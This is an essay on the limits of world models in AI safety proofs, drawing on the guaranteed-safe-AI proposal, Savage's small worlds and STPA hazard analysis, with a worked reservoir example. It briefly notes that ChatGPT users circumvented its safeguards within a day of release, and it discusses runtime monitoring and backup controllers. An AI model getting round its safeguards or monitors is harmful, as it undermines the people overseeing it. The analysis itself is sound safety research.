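# Small-world models and the boundary of a world model used for safety proofs

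## What does a safety proof about a world model claim?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never bring about an outcome its designers have ruled out, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. The argument applies directly only to a written description of the trains, signals and track. When such a description covers how an AI system or automatic controller changes its surroundings, researchers call it a world model. Any such model leaves out almost everything, and the statistician Leonard Savage called a problem cut down in this way a small world. How useful a proof is in practice depends a good deal on how the model's makers chose what to leave out, and on whether they had grounds for thinking that it could not matter.

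This question has become important in AI safety because of a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, because testers can find failures but cannot put a firm bound on the ones they have missed. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people mostly care about how those outputs affect the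 world.

### A reservoir and a three-line proof

Take a reservoir with a water level h, which must not go above 10. In each time step the river adds an inflow w of between 0 and 3, and a gate lets out a release u of between 0 and 4, so that the next level is h + w − u. An automatic controller works the gate by one rule: release 4 when h is 7 or more, and otherwise release nothing. The level at the start is somewhere between 0 and 10. Then h never exceeds 10:

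1. If h is between 7 and 10, the next level is h + w − 4, which is at most 10 + 3 − 4 = 9.
2. If h is below 7, the next level is h + w, which is less than 7 + 3 = 10.
3. So a level of at most 10 always leads to another level of at most 10, and the first one is at most 10.

The argument is valid, and it covers every possible sequence of inflows over any length of time, which no number of trial runs could do.

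### The formal version

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition in an appendix. Write S for the set of world states, A for the set of actions and O for the set of observations. For any set X, let Δ(X) stand for all probability distributions over X and P(X) for all subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The definition then needs four functions:

- a policy π : (O × A)∗ × O → Δ(A)
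- a world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
- a safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
- a verifier V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

The policy takes the system's past observations and actions (the star means a sequence of any finite length) and the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over actions. The reservoir's controller is a very simple policy that uses only the latest reading of the level and puts all the probability on a single release.

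The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. For the reservoir, a state is a level, including levels above 10 so that the model can represent an overflow. If the level is 8 and the controller releases 4, the next level lies between 4 and 7, and m(8, 4) contains every distribution over that range, paired with a correct reading of the level. The set contains them all because the engineers know only the range of possible inflows. If they knew how likely each inflow was, the set would shrink to one distribution. The probabilities within each distribution represent ordinary chance, and the set represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, since it is hard to model both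 accurately and legibly. The model allows a whole class of behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against each.

The specification gives a score between 0 and 1 to a policy paired with a model. For the reservoir, the score is 1 if the level stays at or below 10 whatever the inflows, and 0 if it can go higher. The verifier computes or estimates that score. It returns a set of values because it may only be able to bound the score, for example between 0.999 and 1. Here the three-line proof serves as the verifier and shows that the score is exactly 1. A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) falls within some permissible set.

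Both ψ and V take a policy and a model as inputs, not the world itself. A sound reservoir and one with a crack in its wall have the same tuple and would get the same certificate. A further condition connects m to an actual river. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition in words in their main text, but no symbol in the appendix represents it.

### What has to be in the model

That condition is the third criterion in their main definition. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, should over-approximate them conservatively. They then make a remark that seems to conflict with this criterion, saying that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. They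 add in a footnote that the model need not predict arbitrary properties of the world, nor be precise about the ones it does predict.

The boundary of a model is the line between the variables it represents and those it leaves out or treats as given. An exogenous variable is one whose value the model takes from outside and does not explain. In the reservoir model, h and u lie inside the boundary, and the inflow w is exogenous because the model specifies its range but not where the water comes from. Everything else is an omitted variable, whether it is irrelevant, like the colour of the gatehouse, or important, like the state of the wall. An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If the river in fact never delivers less than 0.2 or more than 2.6 per step, the range from 0 to 3 over-approximates its inflow, and a proof that covers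 this range also covers the river.

Both the criterion and the remark call for a model that includes what is relevant and omits the rest, but finding out whether something is relevant can require a model that includes it. Suppose there is a second dam upstream. Whether it affects the level h depends on the valley, and an engineer needs a model that includes the dam to work that out. If she has never heard of the dam, her model will appear complete to her. The criterion and the remark are therefore compatible only if she has some test, short of modelling everything, that can show that whatever she has left out cannot matter. Dalrymple and colleagues do not supply such a test, and it is not obvious that one exists.

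They respond to the broader worry that the world is too complicated to model by allowing a world model to include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. In their simplest case, someone has reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and each step is a day, the reservoir's guarantee for a year is about 69 per cent. The value of ε has to come from outside the model. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true only of the assumptions somebody wrote down, which do not include the upstream dam.

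### Omitted influences and omitted harms

The dam is an example of an omitted influence, meaning a variable outside the model that affects something in the specification. Suppose its operator empties it quickly and the inflow w jumps to 5 for one step. If the level was 6.9, the controller releases nothing and the level rises to 11.9, which is over the limit. The theorem is still true because it assumes that w stays between 0 and 3, but the river no longer meets that assumption.

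An engineer who learned of the dam could over-approximate its effect by widening the range of w. Line 2 of the proof has no slack, so a maximum inflow above 3 would require a different rule. Above 4, no rule works, because the river can add more in every step than the gate can remove. An omitted influence would still show up on the gauge as a rise that the model did not allow. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for such signs and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

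Testing a world model beforehand can fail to expose an omitted influence. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied language models that write the rules of a game as a program, which a planning algorithm then uses to search for good moves. The usual acceptance test compares the program with the true game on moves from randomly played games. He altered a small board game so that a tiebreak rule decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of competently played ones. A program without the rule passed the test with 100 per cent accuracy and was right about at least 98 per cent of the states the planner visited. An agent planning with that program still scored only 0.404 against an opponent that had the true rules, where an even match gives 0.495.

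He built the game to produce the effect, and found no such gap in small games with fully stated rules. The mechanism still looks general, because good play leads directly to the part of the game where the rule matters, which random play rarely reaches. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a hypothetical warehouse robot with the same problem. It trains in the main corridor, then chooses a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model never learned about the forklifts that drive there. A system that optimises against a model may therefore encounter the model's omissions more often than chance would suggest.

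The other kind of omission is an omitted harm, which is damage to something the specification doesn't mention. For example, a town might lie below the reservoir, on a channel that can carry a release of 3 but not 4. If the inflow is 3 in every step, which the model allows, a level that starts at 9 runs 9, 8, 7, 6 and back to 9. The controller releases 4 at levels 9, 8 and 7 and nothing at 6, so the town floods in three steps out of every four, and people drown. Yet the level never passes 9, and all three lines of the proof hold for the real reservoir as well as for the model.

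Releasing 3 instead of 4 at levels of 7 and above would not harm the town. It would also keep h at or below 10, since 10 + 3 − 3 = 10. The specification gives both rules the same score of 1, and nothing in the model favours the harmless one.

The remedies for omitted influences do not help here. Widening the range of w allows h to vary in more ways, but h still does not represent flooding in the streets. A monitor comparing the gauge with the model's predictions would find no discrepancy. The discount of (1 − ε)ⁿ does not help either, because the model can be right at every step, with ε equal to zero. Read literally, the completeness criterion requires the model to include only effects relevant to the specification. The model meets it, because the specification is about h and the town has no effect on h. A narrower specification makes this criterion easier to meet.

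Under the framework's first criterion, the specification should encode society's view of acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. A specification that overlooks a town presumably fails this criterion. But adding "and nobody downstream comes to harm" means adding the channel, its banks and the houses to the world model, so the model's boundary changes whenever the specification does. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, and the model would have to contain them.

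Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, make a related point about models learned from data. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting a system's reward and still differ in something the system needs to know to choose a safe action. In the reservoir model, a level of 8 on an ordinary day and a level of 8 during a fair on the river bank are the same state.

The two kinds of omission can also overlap. If the townspeople call the control room and get the gate shut while the level is at 9, an inflow of 3 raises it to 12. The town then influences h because the controller was harming the town.

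### Verifiable world models in 2026

In 2026, work on verifiable world models still consists largely of tools and research agendas. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann gives priority to tooling and, among applications, to cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions. According to Delgrange, methods for verifying agents while they learn either require an accurate model or known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard the guaranteed-safe proposals as speculative.

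Language models can now draft world models, and so decide what those models include. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on turning written scenarios into formal games with states, actions, observations and transition probabilities, much the same components as m. For nine games with a reference model to compare against, 134 of 135 attempts passed a strict check for internal consistency, and 28 matched the reference exactly. The mismatches came mostly from structure the language models had added. In open-ended situations, such as decisions over scarce resources, four of the five mostly left things out, reproducing between 21 and 38 per cent of the expected structure. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a situation can have several reasonable formalisations and the scoring penalises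 changes in the level of detail. But a verifier would have accepted any of the 134 internally consistent attempts as a well-formed model to prove things about.

In one narrow setting, researchers have checked what a model may leave out. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) studies proofs about a game that rely on a machine-learned model of it. The paper notes that good results from the model do not establish that a proof carries over to the game itself. For a proof to carry over, the model need not cover every move; it is enough that it reproduces the game's optimal winning sequences. The researchers checked sufficient conditions for this transfer on graphs they derived from the game's own engine. The check depends on having the engine, which contains the whole world the proof is about. Reservoir operators have no equivalent, only a gauge, some rainfall records and what they know about the valley.

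## What is a small world, and when can it stand in for the whole world?

Like reservoir engineers, anyone who makes a decision has to leave most of the world out of their model. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage tried to say when this is legitimate. The book gave economists and statisticians their standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory rests on seven postulates about a person's preferences. If her preferences satisfy them, she chooses as though she had given every state of the world a probability and every outcome a utility (a number for how good it is), and then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

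In its pure form, the theory covers a single decision: how to live the rest of one's life. Savage admitted that this was highly unrealistic. He thought the theory could claim realism only if some of the smaller decisions people face work like small versions of the grand one. To find out when they do, he imagined a grand world, an idealised description of everything that could matter, and asked how a small world taken from it would have to relate to it.

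### How Savage builds a small world

In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or go without a car. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment he would get from each option as certain. But the convertible is more fragile, and it makes up for this only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm region he hopes for. If he expected illness in the family, he would keep the money, and if he expected high inflation, he would be glad to put it into a car. The consequences in the simple analysis are therefore themselves uncertain. Savage thought this was typical of the decisions people isolate for study.

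He made the idea precise as follows. Let S be the set of grand-world states and P the person's probabilities over them. A grand-world act assigns a utility to each state in S. A small world then needs two ingredients:

- Its states are groups of grand-world states that form a partition of S, so that every grand-world state belongs to exactly one group.
- Its consequences are a finite set of grand-world acts.

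"Owning the convertible" is a consequence in Jones's small world but an uncertain prospect in the grand world. A small-world act assigns a consequence to each small-world state, which is a group of grand-world states. Every small-world act corresponds to one grand-world act. In a given grand-world state, that act's utility is what the consequence assigned to the state's group is worth in that particular state. Jones prefers one small-world act to another exactly when he prefers the first's corresponding grand-world act to the second's.

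The reservoir model has the same structure. A level of 8 stands for every complete state of the valley in which the gauge reads 8. The specification gives the outcome "the level never passes 10" a fixed score of 1, although in the grand world that outcome is still an uncertain prospect that may include a flooded town.

### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all seven postulates. It is a microcosm if, in addition, the small-world probability of every small-world event B equals its grand-world probability P(B), and the small-world utility of every consequence equals its expected utility in the grand world.

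Even when the grand world satisfies all the postulates, a small world inherits only some of them:

| Postulate | What it requires, roughly | Does the small world inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences put all acts in one consistent order | Yes |
| P2 | Only the states where two acts differ matter in comparing them | Yes |
| P3 | Learning that an event has happened does not reorder the consequences, unless it makes them all equivalent | No |
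| P4 | Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Only if there are at most two consequences |
| P5 | The person prefers some consequence to some other | No |
| P6 | The states can be split into events so unlikely that changing an act on any one of them leaves a strict preference intact | No |
| P7 | A technical rule that matters for acts with infinitely many consequences | Yes, because the consequences are finite in number |

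A small world is therefore a pseudo-microcosm exactly when it satisfies P3 to P6. Savage argued that one can usually repair a small world that fails these postulates by embedding it in a somewhat larger one. He also found, to his surprise, that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm always match those of the grand world, though the probabilities may differ.

### Consistent and still wrong

The mismatch follows from a short derivation. Suppose the consequence g is better on average than the consequence f, so that E(g − f), the expected gain from having g instead of f, is positive. Suppose also that a bet gives g if the event B happens and f otherwise.

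1. In the grand world, the bet is worth E(f) plus whatever g adds in the states where B happens. Its expected utility is E(f) + P(B) · E(g − f | B).
2. In the small world, f and g are fixed prizes. If Q(B) is the small-world probability of B, the bet is worth E(f) + Q(B) · E(g − f).
3. Both expressions describe the same preferences, so they must be equal. Hence Q(B) = P(B) · E(g − f | B) / E(g − f).

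Suppose f is having no car, g is owning the convertible, and B is the event that Jones gets his holiday. Jones gives B a probability of 0.5. The convertible adds 3 units of utility if he gets the holiday and 1 if he does not, an average of 2. Then Q(B) is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75. Jones would pay the same for a ticket that wins the convertible if he gets his holiday as for one that wins it if a spinner stops on a region covering three quarters of the dial. Someone who treated the car as a fixed prize would conclude that Jones thinks the holiday is three times as likely as not.

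Savage's own example is more abstract and gives the same answer. His grand world is a unit square with probability spread evenly over it. The small-world states are the vertical lines, so the small world records a point's horizontal position x but not its height. The consequences are zero and multiples of some positive function h. He showed that the small-world probability has a density q(x), equal to the average of h along the line at x divided by its average over the whole square. If h is 3 on the left half and 1 on the right, q is 1.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The left half then has a probability of 0.75 in the small world, compared with 0.5 in the grand world. The two probabilities agree only if q is 1 for every x, which Savage said is not typically the case.

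This does not cause Jones to make bad choices. His preferences among tickets come from the grand world, and Q combined with the small-world utilities reproduces them exactly. The error appears when somebody uses the small-world value of 0.75 as the probability of the holiday, for instance to decide whether to sell him cancellation insurance. Observing more of his choices among these tickets would not reveal the error, because a probability of 0.75 with a constant gain of 2 fits those choices just as well as a probability of 0.5 with gains of 3 and 1.

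Adding a prize that improved Jones's life by the same amount whether or not he got his holiday would expose the error. To win that prize, he would rather bet on a spinner with a 60 per cent chance than on getting the holiday, but to win the convertible, he would rather bet on the holiday. This reversal violates P4, so the enlarged small world is no longer even a pseudo-microcosm.

### Savage's condition and his verdict on it

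A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm only if E(g − f | B) equals E(g − f) for every pair of consequences f and g and every small-world event B with positive probability. The average advantage of one consequence over another must be the same whichever small-world event is true. If the small world is known to satisfy the postulates, checking one pair whose expected utilities differ is enough.

Two consequences with a fixed utility in every grand-world state would pass this check automatically. Savage took some comfort from this, but conceded that the idea of such a consequence takes the grand world rather seriously. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, explain why such consequences are hard to find. Savage's full theory assumes that every consequence is available in every state. In another of his examples, a man making an omelette has five good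 eggs in a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. The theory requires him to put a value on a good six-egg omelette made from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, each with the same consequence in every state, are enough, provided that one is better than the other and that every act has finitely many consequences. This assumption is much weaker, but someone still has to find two prizes whose value is independent of everything else.

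According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that his own discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the difficulties in assuming that utilities do not depend on the state of the world. Without that assumption, a person's preferences do not determine a unique set of probabilities.

Savage thought people could sometimes confidently assume that the condition holds, as in an ordinary lottery. The numbers drawn have no bearing on the rest of a person's life, except through the prizes, so the value of a car to her is statistically independent of the draw, which implies his condition. But he had no formal analysis of where such confidence comes from. He thought the chance of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote, but called the lack of a criterion that people could apply in practice "ground for caution".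 His caution seems better supported than his belief that the chance is remote, since he also remarked that a mismatch is the typical case in the square.

### Should a small world match a grand one at all?

Later writers disagree about how to handle a condition that nobody can check. One response is to confine Savage's theory to problems small enough to think through completely. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, a world is small if a person can work out in advance what she would believe after every piece of information she might receive. She starts with gut feelings about all these cases and adjusts them until they are consistent with one another. Her judgements form a single set of probabilities only after this adjustment. *Making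 decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

Binmore's test differs from Savage's condition on probabilities. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which fits the previous section's finding that researchers with a game's own engine could check what their model left out. Reservoir engineers who don't know about the upstream dam fail his test, however consistent their probabilities are. Binmore adds that Savage's postulates require only consistency, not accuracy.

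Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, and their probabilities and preferences within them, rather than cutting small worlds out of a larger one that already exists. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. Savage's lottery case fits this view well because a game of chance is the example for which Savage could say why the omitted facts do not matter. For other problems, Shafer's view requires the analyst to defend the comparison case by case.

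The philosopher James Joyce holds that a person choosing in a small world should try to choose as she would after refining it by splitting its states and outcomes more finely. Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, which makes it easier to define each one precisely and say how they relate.

Joyce also objected that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) proposes to repair it by having the person consider rival causal models of her situation, each specifying what would follow if she intervened. She can then work out how her act would affect the variables in each model, but she still has to decide which variables to include.

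Anticipating refinement works when a person has some idea of what the refinement will contain. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 1989) gives an example in which one more consideration changes the result. A man is choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and renting an economy car worth 2 units of utility. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 3.4. He then considers how his department chairman will react. The values fall to 8 and −4, which lowers the expected utility to 0.8 and makes the economy car the better choice.

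Loui says that on Savage's view such a reversal is impossible, because everything left implicit has already affected the preferences. This holds for Jones, whose preferences among tickets come from the grand world, so describing more of that world cannot change them. But the man renting a car has no grand-world preferences to consult and has to calculate his preferences from the model in front of him, as does an engineer with a world model. Loui proposes treating each analysis as a defeasible argument, one that a more complete analysis can overturn, and enlarging the model until it is time to act. This suggests testing a conclusion by enlarging the model, but it cannot establish whether the final model still omits something that would reverse the conclusion.

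### When something new turns up

Other theorists have asked how a person should revise her probabilities when she discovers a possibility she had not considered. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, distinguishes two shortcomings in her picture of the world. It can be too coarse, as when a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant treats a tsunami as a single possibility without asking which direction it might come from. It can also fail to be exhaustive, as when the planner does not think of tsunamis at all. Dietrich likens the person's states to Savage's small-world states but lets them change, whereas Savage keeps them fixed.

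The best-known rule for such changes comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who called it reverse Bayesianism in a 2013 paper. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F), where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events the person could already describe. Suppose the planner gives a quiet year a probability of 0.9 and a severe storm 0.1, then learns about tsunamis and gives them 0.05. Under the rule, the probability of a quiet year drops to 0.855 and that of a storm to 0.095, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one.

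Dietrich derives a similar rule from six axioms that extend Savage's. In his theory the person generally has to revise her utilities as well as her probabilities, whereas in Karni and Vierø's only the probabilities change. If her awareness never changes, his axioms reduce to Savage's.

The ratio rule does not determine the 0.05. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), later work by Karni and Vierø covers people who know they are unaware of some things and can therefore hold beliefs about future discoveries. Such a person can set aside some probability for surprises and revise it as she makes observations, even familiar ones. But the starting figure is still her own judgement, and the axioms do not ensure that it is accurate.

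It is also debatable whether the old ratios should survive. Binmore argues that after a real surprise a person may sensibly change her mind about which of two familiar events is more likely, because she may now see implications she had never worked out. An engineer who learns about the upstream dam might well reconsider how often high inflows follow one another. *Unforeseen Evidence* partly reconciles the two views with a more general updating rule, which reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the discovery carries no ordinary evidence against any of the old possibilities. If it does carry such evidence, the person also conditions on it, and the old ratios can shift. The rule does not cover Binmore's case, where she changes her mind because she has thought harder about what she already knew.

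Binmore proposes that a person keep her old probabilities for events she could already describe, and give each new event a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. The lower bound is the probability of the largest old event contained in the new one, and the upper bound is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. In his example, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is one third, and the probability of drawing white is between 0 and two thirds. Binmore averages the two bounds to evaluate a gamble, but someone trying to rule out a disaster would use the upper bound.

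### What a safety bound needs

Savage's formula concerns probabilities inferred from preferences, so this distortion doesn't affect a flood frequency calculated from river records. The wider problem remains, because a model can pass every test of internal consistency and still not match the world it came from. Djaffal and colleagues had language models write models of games, and most of these were internally consistent but did not match their references.

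But a safety case does not need a microcosm. Savage wanted the small-world probability of every event to equal the grand-world one, so that people could rely on it for any decision. Even decision rules that penalise distance from a possibly wrong model are less strict than that. For a safety bound, any error in the model only has to be on the cautious side. If B is the disaster and its true probability is 0.5, a model that puts it at 0.75 is wrong, but the worst it can do is make engineers reject an acceptable design. Similarly, the reservoir proof still holds if it assumes a wider range of inflows than the river's own.

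Whether an error is cautious depends on the harm. The model that gives B a probability of 0.75 gives its complement 0.25, although the true figure is 0.5 for both. If the disaster occurs when B does not happen, the model understates the danger by half. Any single distribution that differs from the true one understates the probability of some event, because the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. A set of distributions avoids this if it includes the true one, because the highest probability in the set for any event is then at least the true probability. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues can be cautious in this way because they return sets of distributions.

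The formula for Q also shows how much one must know about the grand world to get an upper bound on P(B). Suppose the gain from f to g is always positive, and its largest value is at most k times its smallest. Then E(g − f | B) is at least E(g − f)/k, so P(B) is at most k times Q(B). With k = 3, as in Jones's case, a small-world probability of 0.25 guarantees that the true probability is at most 0.75. The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the equality Savage could not verify. Someone must still know that the convertible is never worth more than three times as much to Jones in one state as in another, which can't be established from his choices among tickets.

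## How do engineers decide what is inside the system?

Safety engineers, like Savage, have no test for omitted variables, but they have to draw a boundary before they can start work. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has an explicit rule for drawing it. STPA is a form of hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could cause harm, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has been developing it since 2004. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to put inside the boundary whatever the system's designers have some control over, and to treat everything else as the environment.

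### How STPA works

The analyst begins by identifying losses, which are harms to things the stakeholders value, such as human life, property or the success of a mission. She then identifies hazards, which are system states or sets of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard at the reservoir is a level above 10, the constraint is that the level must stay at or below 10, which the three-line proof established.

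Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. At the reservoir, an operator sets the controller's rule, the controller moves the gate, and the gauge reports the level. She then works through the commands, looking for contexts in which each would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four cases, shown here for a reservoir with an inflow of 3:

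| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The gate stays shut at a level of 8, and the level rises to 11 |
| The controller gives it in the wrong context or amount | The gate releases 4 into a channel that can carry only 3 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The gate opens one step late at a level of 9, and the level has already reached 12 |
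| It stops too soon or lasts too long | At a level of 10 the gate closes halfway through the step, releases 2 instead of 4, and the level rises to 11 |

Finally, she writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, the gauge might stick at 6 while the water is at 9, so the controller keeps the gate shut. Or the controller might send the right command to a gate that has jammed.

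Leveson and Thomas say their four categories are provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a given command can be unsafe, not to the lists of losses and hazards. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, says that no tools exist for identifying hazards, which takes expertise and subjective judgement. She adds that identifying them is usually not difficult, and that analysts make most of their mistakes in later steps.

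### Why the boundary follows control

Leveson concedes that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, because a system is an abstraction and an analyst can draw its edges anywhere. She bases the boundary on what designers control because they can be responsible only for what they can change. Any hazard they are supposed to prevent must therefore be under their control. She separates hazards from losses because a loss can also depend on things designers do not control.

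Leveson and Thomas illustrate the rule with a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the city is, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment.

Suppose each of these three factors is either present or absent. Only one of the eight combinations, the one with all three present, leads to deaths. Preventing the release rules that combination out, however often the wind blows towards the city. An ordinary risk calculation would include how often it does. If the chance of a release is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the wind would carry it to the city one time in ten, the chance of deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year. Including the wind makes this estimate ten times lower, but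 the estimate is wrong if the weather records are wrong. An STPA analyst can leave the wind out of her model because she assumes that it always blows towards the city.

In symbols, let x be the state of the system, and let E be the set of environments that could occur. The set of hazardous states is then

H = {x : x leads to a loss in at least one environment e in E}.

If the system never enters H, no loss occurs in any environment in E, so the model has to represent only x. Some states in H would be harmless in the actual weather, so any error is on the side of caution, as a safety bound requires.

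This caution also helps when the environment changes. Leveson notes that companies may build dangerous plants far from towns, but people later move closer for jobs or cheap land. If a plant's safety depended on the empty fields around it, it would become unsafe even though the plant itself had not changed.

### Where the worst-case argument stops

The argument works for anything that acts between the hazard and the loss, such as wind, which matters only after radioactive material has escaped. But an earthquake can cause the release. Engineers who assume the worst about earthquakes still cannot leave them out, because they have to design a plant that withstands them.

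Analysts look for such causes when they write loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, provides a diagram of possible causes, including an "unidentified or out-of-range disturbance", and notes that it is only a starting point. A surge from the dam upstream of the reservoir would be such a disturbance. The diagram might prompt an engineer to look upstream, but she would have to learn about the dam from another source.

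Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, include a step for adding disturbances from controllers and processes outside the model. They say analysts can skip this step if those disturbances are not relevant to the analysis. Dalrymple and colleagues also made their world model's coverage depend on relevance, but neither group gives a test for relevance.

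Another difficulty is that almost any state leads to a loss in a bad enough environment. An aircraft in flight can crash in a violent storm, so the definition of a hazard would seem to include flying, which an aircraft can't avoid. Leveson and Thomas solve this by requiring that a hazard be a state the designers want to prevent, not one the system must be in to do its job. But this condition removes from H some states that lead to losses in some environments, so avoiding the remaining hazards no longer rules out every loss. The analyst therefore needs to know about the weather to decide which storms the aircraft must survive.

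### Boundaries in other methods

Older methods mostly work within a boundary set by the design documents. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an accident or other unwanted event and works down through its possible causes to faults in individual components. In failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, she starts with the components and works up, listing how each could fail and what would follow. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, object that such methods focus on failures and can miss accidents caused by design errors or by interactions between components. According to Thomas, the model of accidents behind these methods excludes behaviour that the designers intended. The methods could therefore miss the flooding of the town below the reservoir, because the gate releases 4 as its designers intended and nothing fails.

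Leveson uses an automatic door to show why studying components one at a time cannot reveal every hazard. When the door is considered alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a burning building, failing to open is also a hazard, and on a train, so is opening between stations. An engineer who knows only the door cannot tell which of these hazards apply.

Carmakers have international standards that address the boundary. One of them, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following it begin with an item definition, which describes the systems that carry out a vehicle function, such as emergency braking. The definition also records where the item ends and what the engineers assume about the things it interacts with. A thesis by Mallya (2015) maps the results of STPA onto this early phase of the standard.

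ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Engineers applying it classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown, then try to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis and testing. They accept that their list of known scenarios is incomplete, although nobody can count the missing ones.

### Does STPA find more?

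Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method for some of the evidence. Other researchers have had mixed results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students derive software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. The averages were:

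| Method | Recall (share of requirements) | Coverage (share of requirement types) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest, which does not fit the claim about cost. The students had little experience with safety analysis and only two hours for each task, and each method's averages come from three sessions.

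The experiment also provides little evidence about what all the methods leave out. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each method's recall by dividing the number of requirements it produced by the total from all three. The three recall figures add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counted repeats separately. Either way, a requirement that every group missed would not have affected the scores.

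*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues) found that the two methods gave similar results for a forward collision avoidance system. This was a single case, and the STPA results came from an earlier study.

Changing the boundary can also change which hazards STPA finds. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with DeepSTPA, a version that also models the development process and models the machine-learning functions in finer detail. Standard STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, though DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. This is unsurprising, since a model with more control actions gives the analyst more places to look for unsafe ones.

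### Whose losses count?

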